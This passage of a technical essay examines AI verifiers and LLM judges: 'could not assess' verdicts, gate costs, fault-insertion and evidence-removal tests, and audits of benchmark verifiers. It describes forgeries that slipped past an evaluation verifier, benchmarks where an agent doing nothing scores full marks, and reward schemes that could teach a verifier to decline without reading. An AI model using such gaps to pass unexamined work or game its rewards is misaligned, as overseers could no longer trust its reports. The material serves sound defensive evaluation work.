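The definition of "met" needs care. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a model that chooses among fixed answers and writes no text. One version of their instructions defined "met" as the described thing being present in the answer. On an item that required a medical answer to contain no harmful inaccuracies, Jev was 30.8 percentage points less accurate with this definition than without it. The likely reason is that a good answer meets this item because something is absent. The item had at most 13 test cases, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

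A verifier that crashes can't fill in its entries, so the program that starts the review should create all ten in advance, each with the verdict `could_not_assess` and the reason `check_failed`, and let the verifier replace them. Jeon's repaired gate has a similar outcome, "unable to determine". The three reviewers now return different results.

| Reviewer | Met | Could not assess | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
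| A | 10 | 0 | None needed |
| B | 6 | 4 | Not observed |
| C | 0 | 10 | Check failed |

B's score range of 60 to 100 follows directly from these entries.

All this assumes that B and C answer "could not assess" whenever they have not examined the relevant part. Suppose instead that a verifier that has not examined it gives this answer with probability $h$ and otherwise answers "met". The formulas for faked evidence in the previous section then apply with $g = 1 - h$. With half coverage and the same numbers as before, the results are as follows.

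| Share of gaps admitted, $h$ | Sound work passed | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 13.6% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 11.1% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 7.0% |
| 1 | 45% | 5.3% |

A verifier that answers "could not assess" for half of the work it didn't examine achieves less than a third of the possible reduction in risk. It still passes many pieces of unexamined work, and any faults in them go undetected.

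### What the gate can do with the answer

A gate can handle a "could not assess" answer in three main ways. It can fail the work, send the requirement to someone who can see the evidence, or pass the work with a stated limit.

The choice depends on costs, as it did for missing results at a release gate. Again, $q$ is the probability of a violation and $L$ the cost of accepting one. Let $R$ be the cost of rejecting sound work and $E$ the cost of getting the evidence and settling the question. The expected costs are

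$$\text{pass: } qL, \qquad \text{fail: } (1-q)R, \qquad \text{send: } E.$$

The table gives invented examples in hours of work, with $q = 0.1$. The best choice in each row is the option with the lowest of the last three figures.

| Case | $L$ | $R$ | $E$ | Pass | Fail | Send |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to a help page | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Change to a login system, colleague has the log | 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 100 | 9 | 2 |
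| Change to a login system, needs an outside audit | 1,000 | 10 | 40 | 100 | 9 | 40 |

Failing the work makes sense when its author can easily supply what is missing or redo the work in a form that is easier to check. NIST's "other than satisfied" in effect fails the work. If the verifier's own tool crashed, the gate should first rerun the check.

Forwarding the requirement makes sense when someone else has better access to the evidence. If the `needed` field lists the payment log, for example, the request can go straight to the person who keeps it. An inconclusive result may need an expert or a different kind of test instead.

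A pass with a stated limit is reasonable when the stakes are low or when getting the missing evidence would take more effort than it is worth. The limit has to stay with the result, for example as "6 of 10 requirements met, 4 not observed".

Sending a doubtful item to another AI judge that has the same material may not help much. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system in which Jev judged first and an LLM judge took over when Jev's confidence was low. This raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even though they chose the confidence thresholds with hindsight. The system often cost less than half as much as using the best LLM judge for everything.

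The system can beat the LLM judge only on items where Jev is confident and right and the LLM judge would have been wrong. There were few such items. The two kinds of judge tended to make the same mistakes. In a sample of Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if their errors had been independent. A reviewer who can open the missing file has an advantage that none of these judges had.

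### How often AI judges say that they cannot assess something

Rao and Callison-Burch compared three LLM judges, Jev, and the Decider, a similar model from Perplexity. All of them could answer "cannot assess" on 1,225 yes-or-no items about chemistry answers and medical conversations, but none ever did.

That doesn't prove they should have. The judges had each full answer, so they could probably have reached a verdict on most items, and the option's definition included the words "use rarely". But the judges disagreed with the human verdicts on 19% to 30% of the items, so more doubt would have been reasonable.

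Some of that doubt was measurable because, in one version of the test, Jev gave the probability that an item was met. On a larger set of chemistry items, Jev's verdict was wrong 46% of the time when this probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. A program could relabel such verdicts "inconclusive" without asking the model to do so. The LLM judges gave only a verdict and an explanation, so this method would not work on their existing output.

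The judges also rated essays, dialogues and other texts on scales. Here the extra answer was "Cannot assess / not applicable", which combines two of the situations described above. The judges chose it for about 1% of ratings or fewer, mostly on one item asking whether a chatbot could recover from its own errors.

| Judge | Times used | On the error-recovery item (25 dialogues) |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 28 | 17 |
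| Decider | 36 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 12 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24 | 14 |

A chatbot that made no errors had nothing to recover from. Five people rated each dialogue, and 29 of their 125 answers on the error-recovery item were "N/A", usually with a note that the chatbot had made no error. Jev also used the option more often on dialogues where more people had answered "N/A": all seven with at least two such answers, seven of the eight with one, and three of the ten with none.

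So these models can recognise that an item may not apply. This is weak evidence that they would recognise missing material, because they were given every dialogue in full. Rao and Callison-Burch also could not tell why the judges used one option and ignored the other, because the two differed in wording, in the instruction to use them rarely, and in the kind of item.

People can give undeserved passes when a form has no "could not assess" option. Jev declined to rate eight replies for factual correctness, including "You're welcome! I'm glad I could help." Seven of the eight contained little or nothing to check. The human annotators had to choose a rating, and they gave six of the eight the top one, which means the reply includes all pertinent facts and has no errors. A reply without facts has no factual errors, so a top rating for it is close to a vacuous pass.

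In the same tests, DeepSeek's model returned an empty response on three of the yes-or-no items. The testing software recorded these as "unmet", and the published accuracy figures count them as verdicts. Three cases hardly affect the results, but if a gate recorded empty responses this way, authors would be asked to fix faults that nobody had found.

### Self-checks that finish but miss the error

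Coding agents' checks of their own work rarely fail outright. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* examined ten command-line agents. LLM judges read the record of each run, located the first complete solution, and classified the check that followed using the three classes introduced earlier (exposed an error, supported a pass, or had no effective result). The researchers then rebuilt each first solution in a fresh environment and ran the official tests on it. These are the averages across the ten agents.

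| Measure | Rate |
|---|---|
| Runs with a complete solution in which the agent checked it | 99.53% |
| Checks with a usable result | 99.36% |
| Incorrect solutions in which the check exposed an error | 61.43% |
| Correct solutions for which the check supported a pass | 90.25% |
| Solutions that were incorrect when the check exposed an error | 92.65% |
| Solutions that were correct when the check supported a pass | 51.52% |

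Only 0.64% of the checks had no effective result. A gate that stopped work only in those cases would therefore have caught very few of the incorrect solutions. Most of the missed errors were in solutions whose checks had finished and found nothing wrong.

Going by the averages, about 31% of the first solutions were correct, compared with about 52% of those that passed the agent's self-check. Passing was therefore weak evidence that a solution was correct. The study doesn't separate errors in parts the agent never tested from errors its tests missed. If narrow tests were the main cause, a verdict on each requirement might help, because an agent could report that its test covered three requirements and left seven open. If the tests covered everything but were too weak, adding a "could not assess" answer would not help.

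The researchers tried to improve the checking itself. A small model wrote a solution, a stronger model tested and repaired it, and the small model then trained on the stronger model's successful tests and repairs. This raised three small models' task success rates by 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points. Before this, agents had repaired only 49.36% of the errors they detected, so better repairs may account for some of the gain.

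### Too few answers of "could not assess", or too many

Models that do other kinds of work also answer when they should decline. *EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites AbstentionBench, a benchmark on which even strong reasoning models often made this mistake. The paper's own system is Shopify's assistant for online merchants, in which a coordinating model passes questions to smaller specialised models. Those smaller models tended to give plausible answers to requests they could not handle.

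Xie and colleagues trained the smaller models to decline with one of four reasons: the request is ambiguous, information is missing, the model lacks the required function, or the request belongs to another model. The coordinator can then ask the merchant a question, send the request elsewhere or try another method. The share of correct responses rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. An LLM judge did part of the grading, and it agreed with experts on 88.3% of a sample. These models answer questions instead of reviewing work, but a reviewer's reasons for declining could guide the next step in the same way.

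Training a model to decline can make it decline too often. To guard against this, Xie and colleagues labelled a request as one to decline only if all their AI judges agreed on the same reason. They also trained on about 12,800 requests the models could handle and 1,086 the models should decline.

A reviewer that answers "could not assess" too often may be avoiding hard requirements, which is especially harmful if it had noticed signs of a fault. In the student surveys described earlier, adding a neutral answer to one question drew people mainly away from "no". If reviewers likewise moved from "not met" to "could not assess", a gate that passes work with a stated limit would let more faults through.

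Some ways of calculating accuracy also favor judges that skip items. On the chatbot dialogues, Gemini 3.8 Flash matched 56.9% of the human ratings, while a version of Jev that could not decline matched 51.6%. The published figures imply that each matched 116 of 225 ratings. Gemini's percentage is higher because Rao and Callison-Burch left out the 21 ratings it declined to give. That is defensible here because people had often declined the same ratings, but a judge that skipped 21 ratings because they were difficult would gain just as much. Accuracy figures should therefore be reported with the number of unanswered items.

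Rewards in training can push a verifier in either direction. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $w$ points and "could not assess" earns $a$ points. A verifier that is right with probability $r$ expects $r - w(1-r)$ from giving a verdict, so it does better to decline when

$$r < \frac{a+w}{1+w}.$$

If $a = 0$ and wrong verdicts lose no points, declining never raises the verifier's expected score. The same is true if they lose 1 point, because a verifier choosing between "met" and "not met" can always expect to be right at least half the time. If they lose 4 points, declining raises the expected score whenever the verifier is less than 80% sure.

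Rewarding every "could not assess" answer creates the opposite problem. Suppose a verifier could become 95% sure of its answer by reading a long file. With $w = 4$, its expected score would then be 0.75 points. If declining earns 0.5 points, reading the file adds only 0.25, and the verifier may learn to decline without reading it. A trainer can avoid this by removing the evidence from some items and scoring those items differently.

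| Verifier's answer | Evidence available | Evidence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 1 | −4 |
| Wrong verdict | −4 | −4 |
| Could not assess | 0 | 1 |

When the evidence is missing, the verifier loses 4 points even for a right verdict, because it must have guessed. Items with missing evidence should be a minority of the training set. If they made up 90% of it, a verifier that always declined would average 0.9 points, while one that read everything and declined only when necessary would average 0.975. At 10%, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.775.

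No published study appears to have tested these rewards on reviewers. The closest work that Xie and colleagues cite is Abstain-R1, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to decline an underspecified request and what to ask instead.

A program can correct some misuse without any training if it logs which files the verifier opens. If a "met" verdict cites a file that the verifier never opened, the program can change the verdict to "could not assess". If the verifier answers "not observed" about a file that it was allowed to read but never tried to open, the program can send the verifier back to read the file.

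## Testing whether a verifier can fail anything

A log of opened files shows where a verifier looked, but not whether it would have reported a fault there. Inserting known faults and counting how many the verifier reports tests this directly. Two other tests check whether its passes depend on the evidence or on its rejection rules. One removes the evidence for a requirement, and the other disables the rules one at a time.

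### Inserting known faults

The test starts with work that experts have already checked.

1. Make one copy of the work for each fault, insert the fault, and write down what it is and where it is.
2. Run the verifier on the faulty copies and on some untouched originals, with the same prompt, tools and time limits as in normal use.
3. Count a fault as detected only if a finding describes that fault.
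4. Report the detection rate for each type of fault, together with the share of originals that raised a false alarm.

Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, tested LLM judges that compare a diagram of a software system's main concepts with a written description of the system. They damaged the diagrams in eleven ways. Five were simple edits, such as deleting a concept. In the other six, a language model helped write an addition that didn't belong, such as a plausible concept that the description doesn't support. A program then compared each issue the judge reported with a short description of the inserted defect. If the judge reported nothing, the defect counted as missed, so an empty list lowered the judge's score.

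According to Hill, the judges detected the inserted defect in 82.4% of 3,282 judgments. But human experts checked the issues that the same judges raised about undamaged diagrams and found only 32% to 64% of them valid, depending on the model. A judge that raises many doubtful issues has more chances to flag an inserted defect, so the test also needs undamaged diagrams.

The rule for matching findings to faults can also distort the result. In Song's comparison of reviewers, described earlier, a finding could get credit for citing the right line even if it described the wrong problem. The program also compared each finding's words with Korean descriptions, but 20 of the 30 same-model reviews in the first run were in English. The 42.7% reported for two same-model reviews, which include that run, may therefore be too low.

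The way Song's 150 errors were made is another reason for caution. According to the study's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 30 pieces of work, inserted five errors into each, and then served as the same-model reviewer. A model might insert errors it can easily spot or errors it tends to overlook, so the comparison with other companies' models could be biased in either direction. Nobody annotated the errors independently, and any genuine mistake a reviewer found in the original text was counted as a false alarm.

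The results also varied between runs, with the three same-model runs finding 56, 37 and 29 of the errors. Depending on which runs Song paired, two same-model reviews covered 30.0% to 42.7% of the errors, and a mixed pair covered 44.7% to 56.7%. The published comparison uses the highest figure from each range.

### Separating coverage from the detection rate

Suppose a team inserts 50 faults at random places in a large program, one per copy, and the verifier reports 20 of them, or 40%. This rate is the product $cd$. The team can separate the two factors by checking the access log to see how many of the faults were in files the verifier opened.

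| | Verifier could open half the files | Verifier opened every file |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in files it opened | 25 | 50 |
| Faults reported | 20 | 20 |
| Estimated coverage, $c$ | 25/50 = 50% | 50/50 = 100% |
| Estimated detection rate, $d$ | 20/25 = 80% | 20/50 = 40% |

Fifty faults give only rough estimates. In the left column, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 37% to 63% for coverage and from 61% to 91% for the detection rate. The team must also place the faults at random, or at least where real faults tend to occur. If the team had deliberately put half of them in locked files, the 50% coverage would reflect only that choice.

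Without a log, the team can run the test twice, first giving the verifier the whole program as usual and then giving it just the file containing each fault. If the verifier reports 20 of the 50 faults the first time and 40 the second, the detection rate is 40/50, or 80%, and coverage is 0.4/0.8, or 50%. This probably underestimates coverage, because faults are easier to spot in a single file than in a whole program.

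### Removing the evidence

A verifier that passes a requirement because of a particular record should stop passing it when that record is removed. You can test this by removing the evidence for requirements the verifier has passed, leaving everything else unchanged, and running the review again. The right answer for those requirements is then "could not assess", and every "met" is a pass without evidence.

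Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, automated this for fact-checking. A model reads a document, labels a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and cites the sentences it relied on. A program deletes those sentences and asks again, for several rounds. If $a_0$ is the model's accuracy before any deletion and $a_1$ its accuracy after the first, measured against the original labels, then its immediate sensitivity is

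$$IS = 1 - \frac{a_1}{a_0}.$$

A value near 1 means that the verdicts disappeared when their evidence was removed, and a value near 0 means that they hardly changed. Deng and colleagues found that models without special training often kept their verdict and cited an irrelevant sentence or none at all. They attribute this largely to what the models remember from training, such as the fact that Queen is a British band. A code reviewer could make the same mistake with a well-known library by confirming what the standard version does without opening the project's modified copy.

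A verdict that stays the same after the deletion isn't always wrong. Another sentence in the document may support the claim, since annotators usually mark only enough evidence to settle it. A safer test uses an invented fact that appears only in the deleted record, such as a made-up account balance.

Automatic rules can also make the model look better than it is. *MiniVer-V* (2026) describes a system for checking claims in short videos, with a rule that returns "insufficient" whenever evidence runs out. The researchers switched this rule off before removing evidence, because it would have produced many of the right answers whatever the model did. With only evidence from the videos, the model still answered "insufficient" in 153 of 195 cases. A team should run the test with such rules on to learn about the whole system, and with them off to learn about the model.

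### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had an LLM judge grade medical answers against HealthBench rubrics. They then trained a small classifier to predict each verdict from the text of the rubric item, without seeing the answer. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88. Always guessing the more common verdict would give a balanced accuracy of 0.5, even though its plain accuracy would be 76% to 89%.

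The finding shows that the wording of an item predicts this judge's verdicts well above chance. It does not prove that the judge ignored the answers, because some items are harder to meet than others. Suppose a perfect judge grades equal numbers of easy items, which 85% of answers meet, and hard items, which 15% meet. A program that guesses "met" for every easy item and "not met" for every hard one would have a balanced accuracy of 0.85 without reading any answers. The finding also does not show whether the judge's verdicts were right, because Bagaria and colleagues compared the classifier only with the judge.

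Bagaria and colleagues also ran a test that controls for differences in difficulty. For each of 493 items, a model wrote one answer meant to meet the item and one meant to violate it, and the judge graded both. The judge passed the first and failed the second in only 37.7% of the pairs. The published counts imply that it passed 59% of the answers meant to meet the item and 40% of those meant to violate it, so a pass from this judge is weak evidence that an answer meets the item.

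In another test, the researchers kept the answer and reversed the meaning of the item. The verdict should then have reversed too, but it did so in 17% of cases for one model's answers and 32% for another's. The judge usually answered "not met" both times, so most of these errors were probably false rejections. The judge in all these tests was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model far weaker than current leading ones. Another small model wrote the paired answers and reversed items. The researchers inspected them, but some may not have worked as intended.

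### Disabling the verifier's own rules

Hill's study, which supplied the earlier definition of a vacuous pass, tests the verifier's code. The verifier checks bundles of evidence about AI evaluations. Each bundle contains some headline numbers, the files behind them and a digital fingerprint of each file. The verifier checks the fingerprints, recalculates the numbers and compares the results with the headline numbers. Bundles that pass go into a public registry.

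An outside engineer, Giulio D'Erme, submitted a bundle that claimed 9,999 verdicts when the evidence held three. He had replaced the contents of the evidence file with `null` and updated its fingerprint to match. The verifier recalculated the numbers from an empty file, found nothing that contradicted the claim, and passed the bundle.

Hill accepted D'Erme's fix, then found four more ways to forge a bundle.

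| Forgery | Why the verifier passed it |
|---|---|
| Write the false totals as text, `"9999"` instead of `9999` | It compared only numbers |
| Delete the check that recalculates a total | No rule required every evidence file to have a check |
| Write "Critical" instead of "critical" for a failed test | Unknown severity labels had a weight of zero, so the vulnerability score fell from 0.45 to 0 |
| Delete the identifying codes from an evidence file | It compared the codes only if they were present |

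The last forgery shows how a check can work and still be easy to avoid. The verifier rejected the bundle and reported the problem when Hill put wrong codes in the file, but it accepted the bundle when Hill deleted the codes.

To find out how much of the verifier had this weakness, Hill listed every line that records a reason for rejecting a bundle. There were 112. A script disabled them one at a time by replacing the line with Python's `pass`, which does nothing:

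```python
if stated != recalculated:
    failures.append("summary-mismatch")    # the script replaces this line with: pass
```

After each deletion, the script ran the 114 ordinary software tests, checked whether a valid bundle still passed, and ran 16 deliberately damaged bundles. A deletion counted as detected if any of these results changed. The tests detected 37 of the 112 deletions, so any of the other 75 rejection rules could have disappeared without changing a result.

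The 16 damaged bundles were meant to prove that the verifier could reject something, but on their own they caught only 10 rule deletions. They could have caught at most 16, one per bundle, because a damaged bundle starts to pass only when the single rule that rejects it is deleted.

Hill then fixed the four bugs and added a damaged bundle for each. The fixes introduced seven new rejection rules, and the tests now detected 39 of 119 deletions. The two additional detections were both among the new rules, so coverage of the original 112 had not improved. The fixes closed four real holes but did not improve the testing of rules that no one had yet attacked.

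Hill then added 75 tests, one for each rule whose deletion had gone undetected, which raised the score to 112 of 119. Hill acknowledges that much of this gain was guaranteed, because a test written to detect the deletion of a particular rule will normally detect it. The work still uncovered two rules that no bundle could trigger. Later, when Hill added a new comparison without a test, the automated build failed because the score had dropped below the required minimum.

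The score eventually reached 143 of 143, but D'Erme found that the verifier still accepted a bundle in which an evidence file was only a link to a file outside the bundle. No rule prohibited this, so the script had no rule to delete. The method had failed to detect the missing rule about unchecked evidence files for the same reason.

### When the test itself checks nothing

Hill records seven times when the study's own tools reported success without measuring what they should have. One script reported that the verifier had refused all 16 damaged bundles when the verifier had never started, because the script counted any error code as a refusal. The first deletion run after the bug fixes scored 119 out of 119 because two ordinary tests were already failing before the first deletion, so every deletion appeared to cause a failure.

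The remedy is to run a control first and count a deletion only after a valid bundle passes and all the ordinary tests succeed. Jeon's test input in which every check fails to run is a useful control for the gate that reads the results.

A test should also check the reason for a rejection. On a standard Windows installation, copying Hill's project changed the line endings in the files, so their fingerprints no longer matched. The verifier still rejected all 20 damaged bundles then in the collection, so a count of rejections would have shown no problem, but for 14 of them it no longer gave the reason they were built to test.

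All the measurements come from one verifier. Hill wrote the verifier, most of its tests, the deletion script and the paper, and every bundle in the registry comes from Hill's own projects. D'Erme's audit is the only outside check. The study shows that a carefully tested verifier can have many unguarded rules, but not how common this is.

The method does not transfer directly to an LLM judge, which has no separate line of code for each reason to reject. A team can still delete a rubric item, or a rule in the gate around the judge, and rerun the tests with its inserted faults. If deleting an item changes no result, either none of the faults tests that item or the judge isn't using it.

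### Auditing the verifiers of AI benchmarks

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tested the official verifiers of six benchmarks for AI agents. They needed reliable verdicts to compare with those of their main project, a system that writes verifiers automatically. Where a benchmark supplied reference solutions, they submitted altered versions, such as one with a step missing or a value slightly wrong. They also submitted runs in which the agent did nothing. For two benchmarks, they deleted checks from the verifier to see whether any of these submissions would reveal that the checks were missing.

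| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 146 | 33 tasks accepted a near-miss, and in 24 more a run that did nothing passed the database check |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 106 | 36 tasks gave full marks to a solution with one part removed |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional work) | 82 | 27 tasks accepted wrong work or rejected correct work |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 33 | 6 tasks accepted defective output |
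| TB-Science 0.1 (scientific research) | 39 | 3 tasks accepted defective output |

The sixth benchmark, MCP-Atlas, uses an LLM judge. Given exactly the same input twice, it changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks.

The easiest test is to submit nothing. This exposes vacuous gates like those in *Bounded Loops*, and 23 of the τ²-bench tasks come close to having one. Their reference solutions leave the database unchanged, and the scoring checked only the database, so an agent that did nothing got full marks.

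Zhang and colleagues used an AI agent to look for some of the defects, and they tested the agent on two verifiers. It reported no defects in the one written to be correct and found the defect they had planted in the other. Two trials are few, but the defects in the table do not depend on the agent's judgement, because the researchers ran each example against the real verifier.

They also checked whether the damaged work was actually wrong. Terminal-Bench's official tests accepted 44 altered versions of the reference results, but 34 of these still met every requirement. Some had lost only a line that printed a message. Counting all 44 as false passes would have overstated the true number, 10, more than fourfold.

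### Inserted faults that are too easy

A verifier may do well on inserted faults and badly on real ones. In the earlier example with full coverage, an 80% detection rate gives a 5.3% risk after an empty list. If the team measured that rate on inserted faults and the verifier detects only 50% of real ones, the true risk is 12.2%, more than twice the team's estimate.

Hill cites work by Just and colleagues on ordinary software testing that gives some evidence of the size of this gap. They studied 357 real faults in five programs. For 73% of the faults, tests that caught common kinds of artificial fault also tended to catch the real one. For another 17%, they found no artificial fault of any kind for which this was true. The figures for LLM judges may be quite different.

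The mix of faults also matters. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 detected 58% of factual errors but only 21% of missing functions. A team that inserted only wrong facts would greatly overestimate its verifier's detection rate if its real problem was omissions. Reporting only the total across Delcourt and colleagues' eleven fault types creates the same problem, because high detection rates on the easy types can hide a type that the judge almost always misses.

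People also tend to insert the faults they have already thought of. Hill's damaged bundles all represented attacks Hill had imagined, and an outsider was the one who tried an empty file. A team can ask someone who did not build the verifier to choose the faults, or put back real bugs that it has since fixed. It can also list the faults that users find after release and count how many the verifier had reported. If the verifier reported 80% of the inserted faults but only 40% of the real ones, counting both those on the list and those it caught before release, the lower figure is the better guide. Even that may be too high, because it leaves out faults that nobody has found yet.
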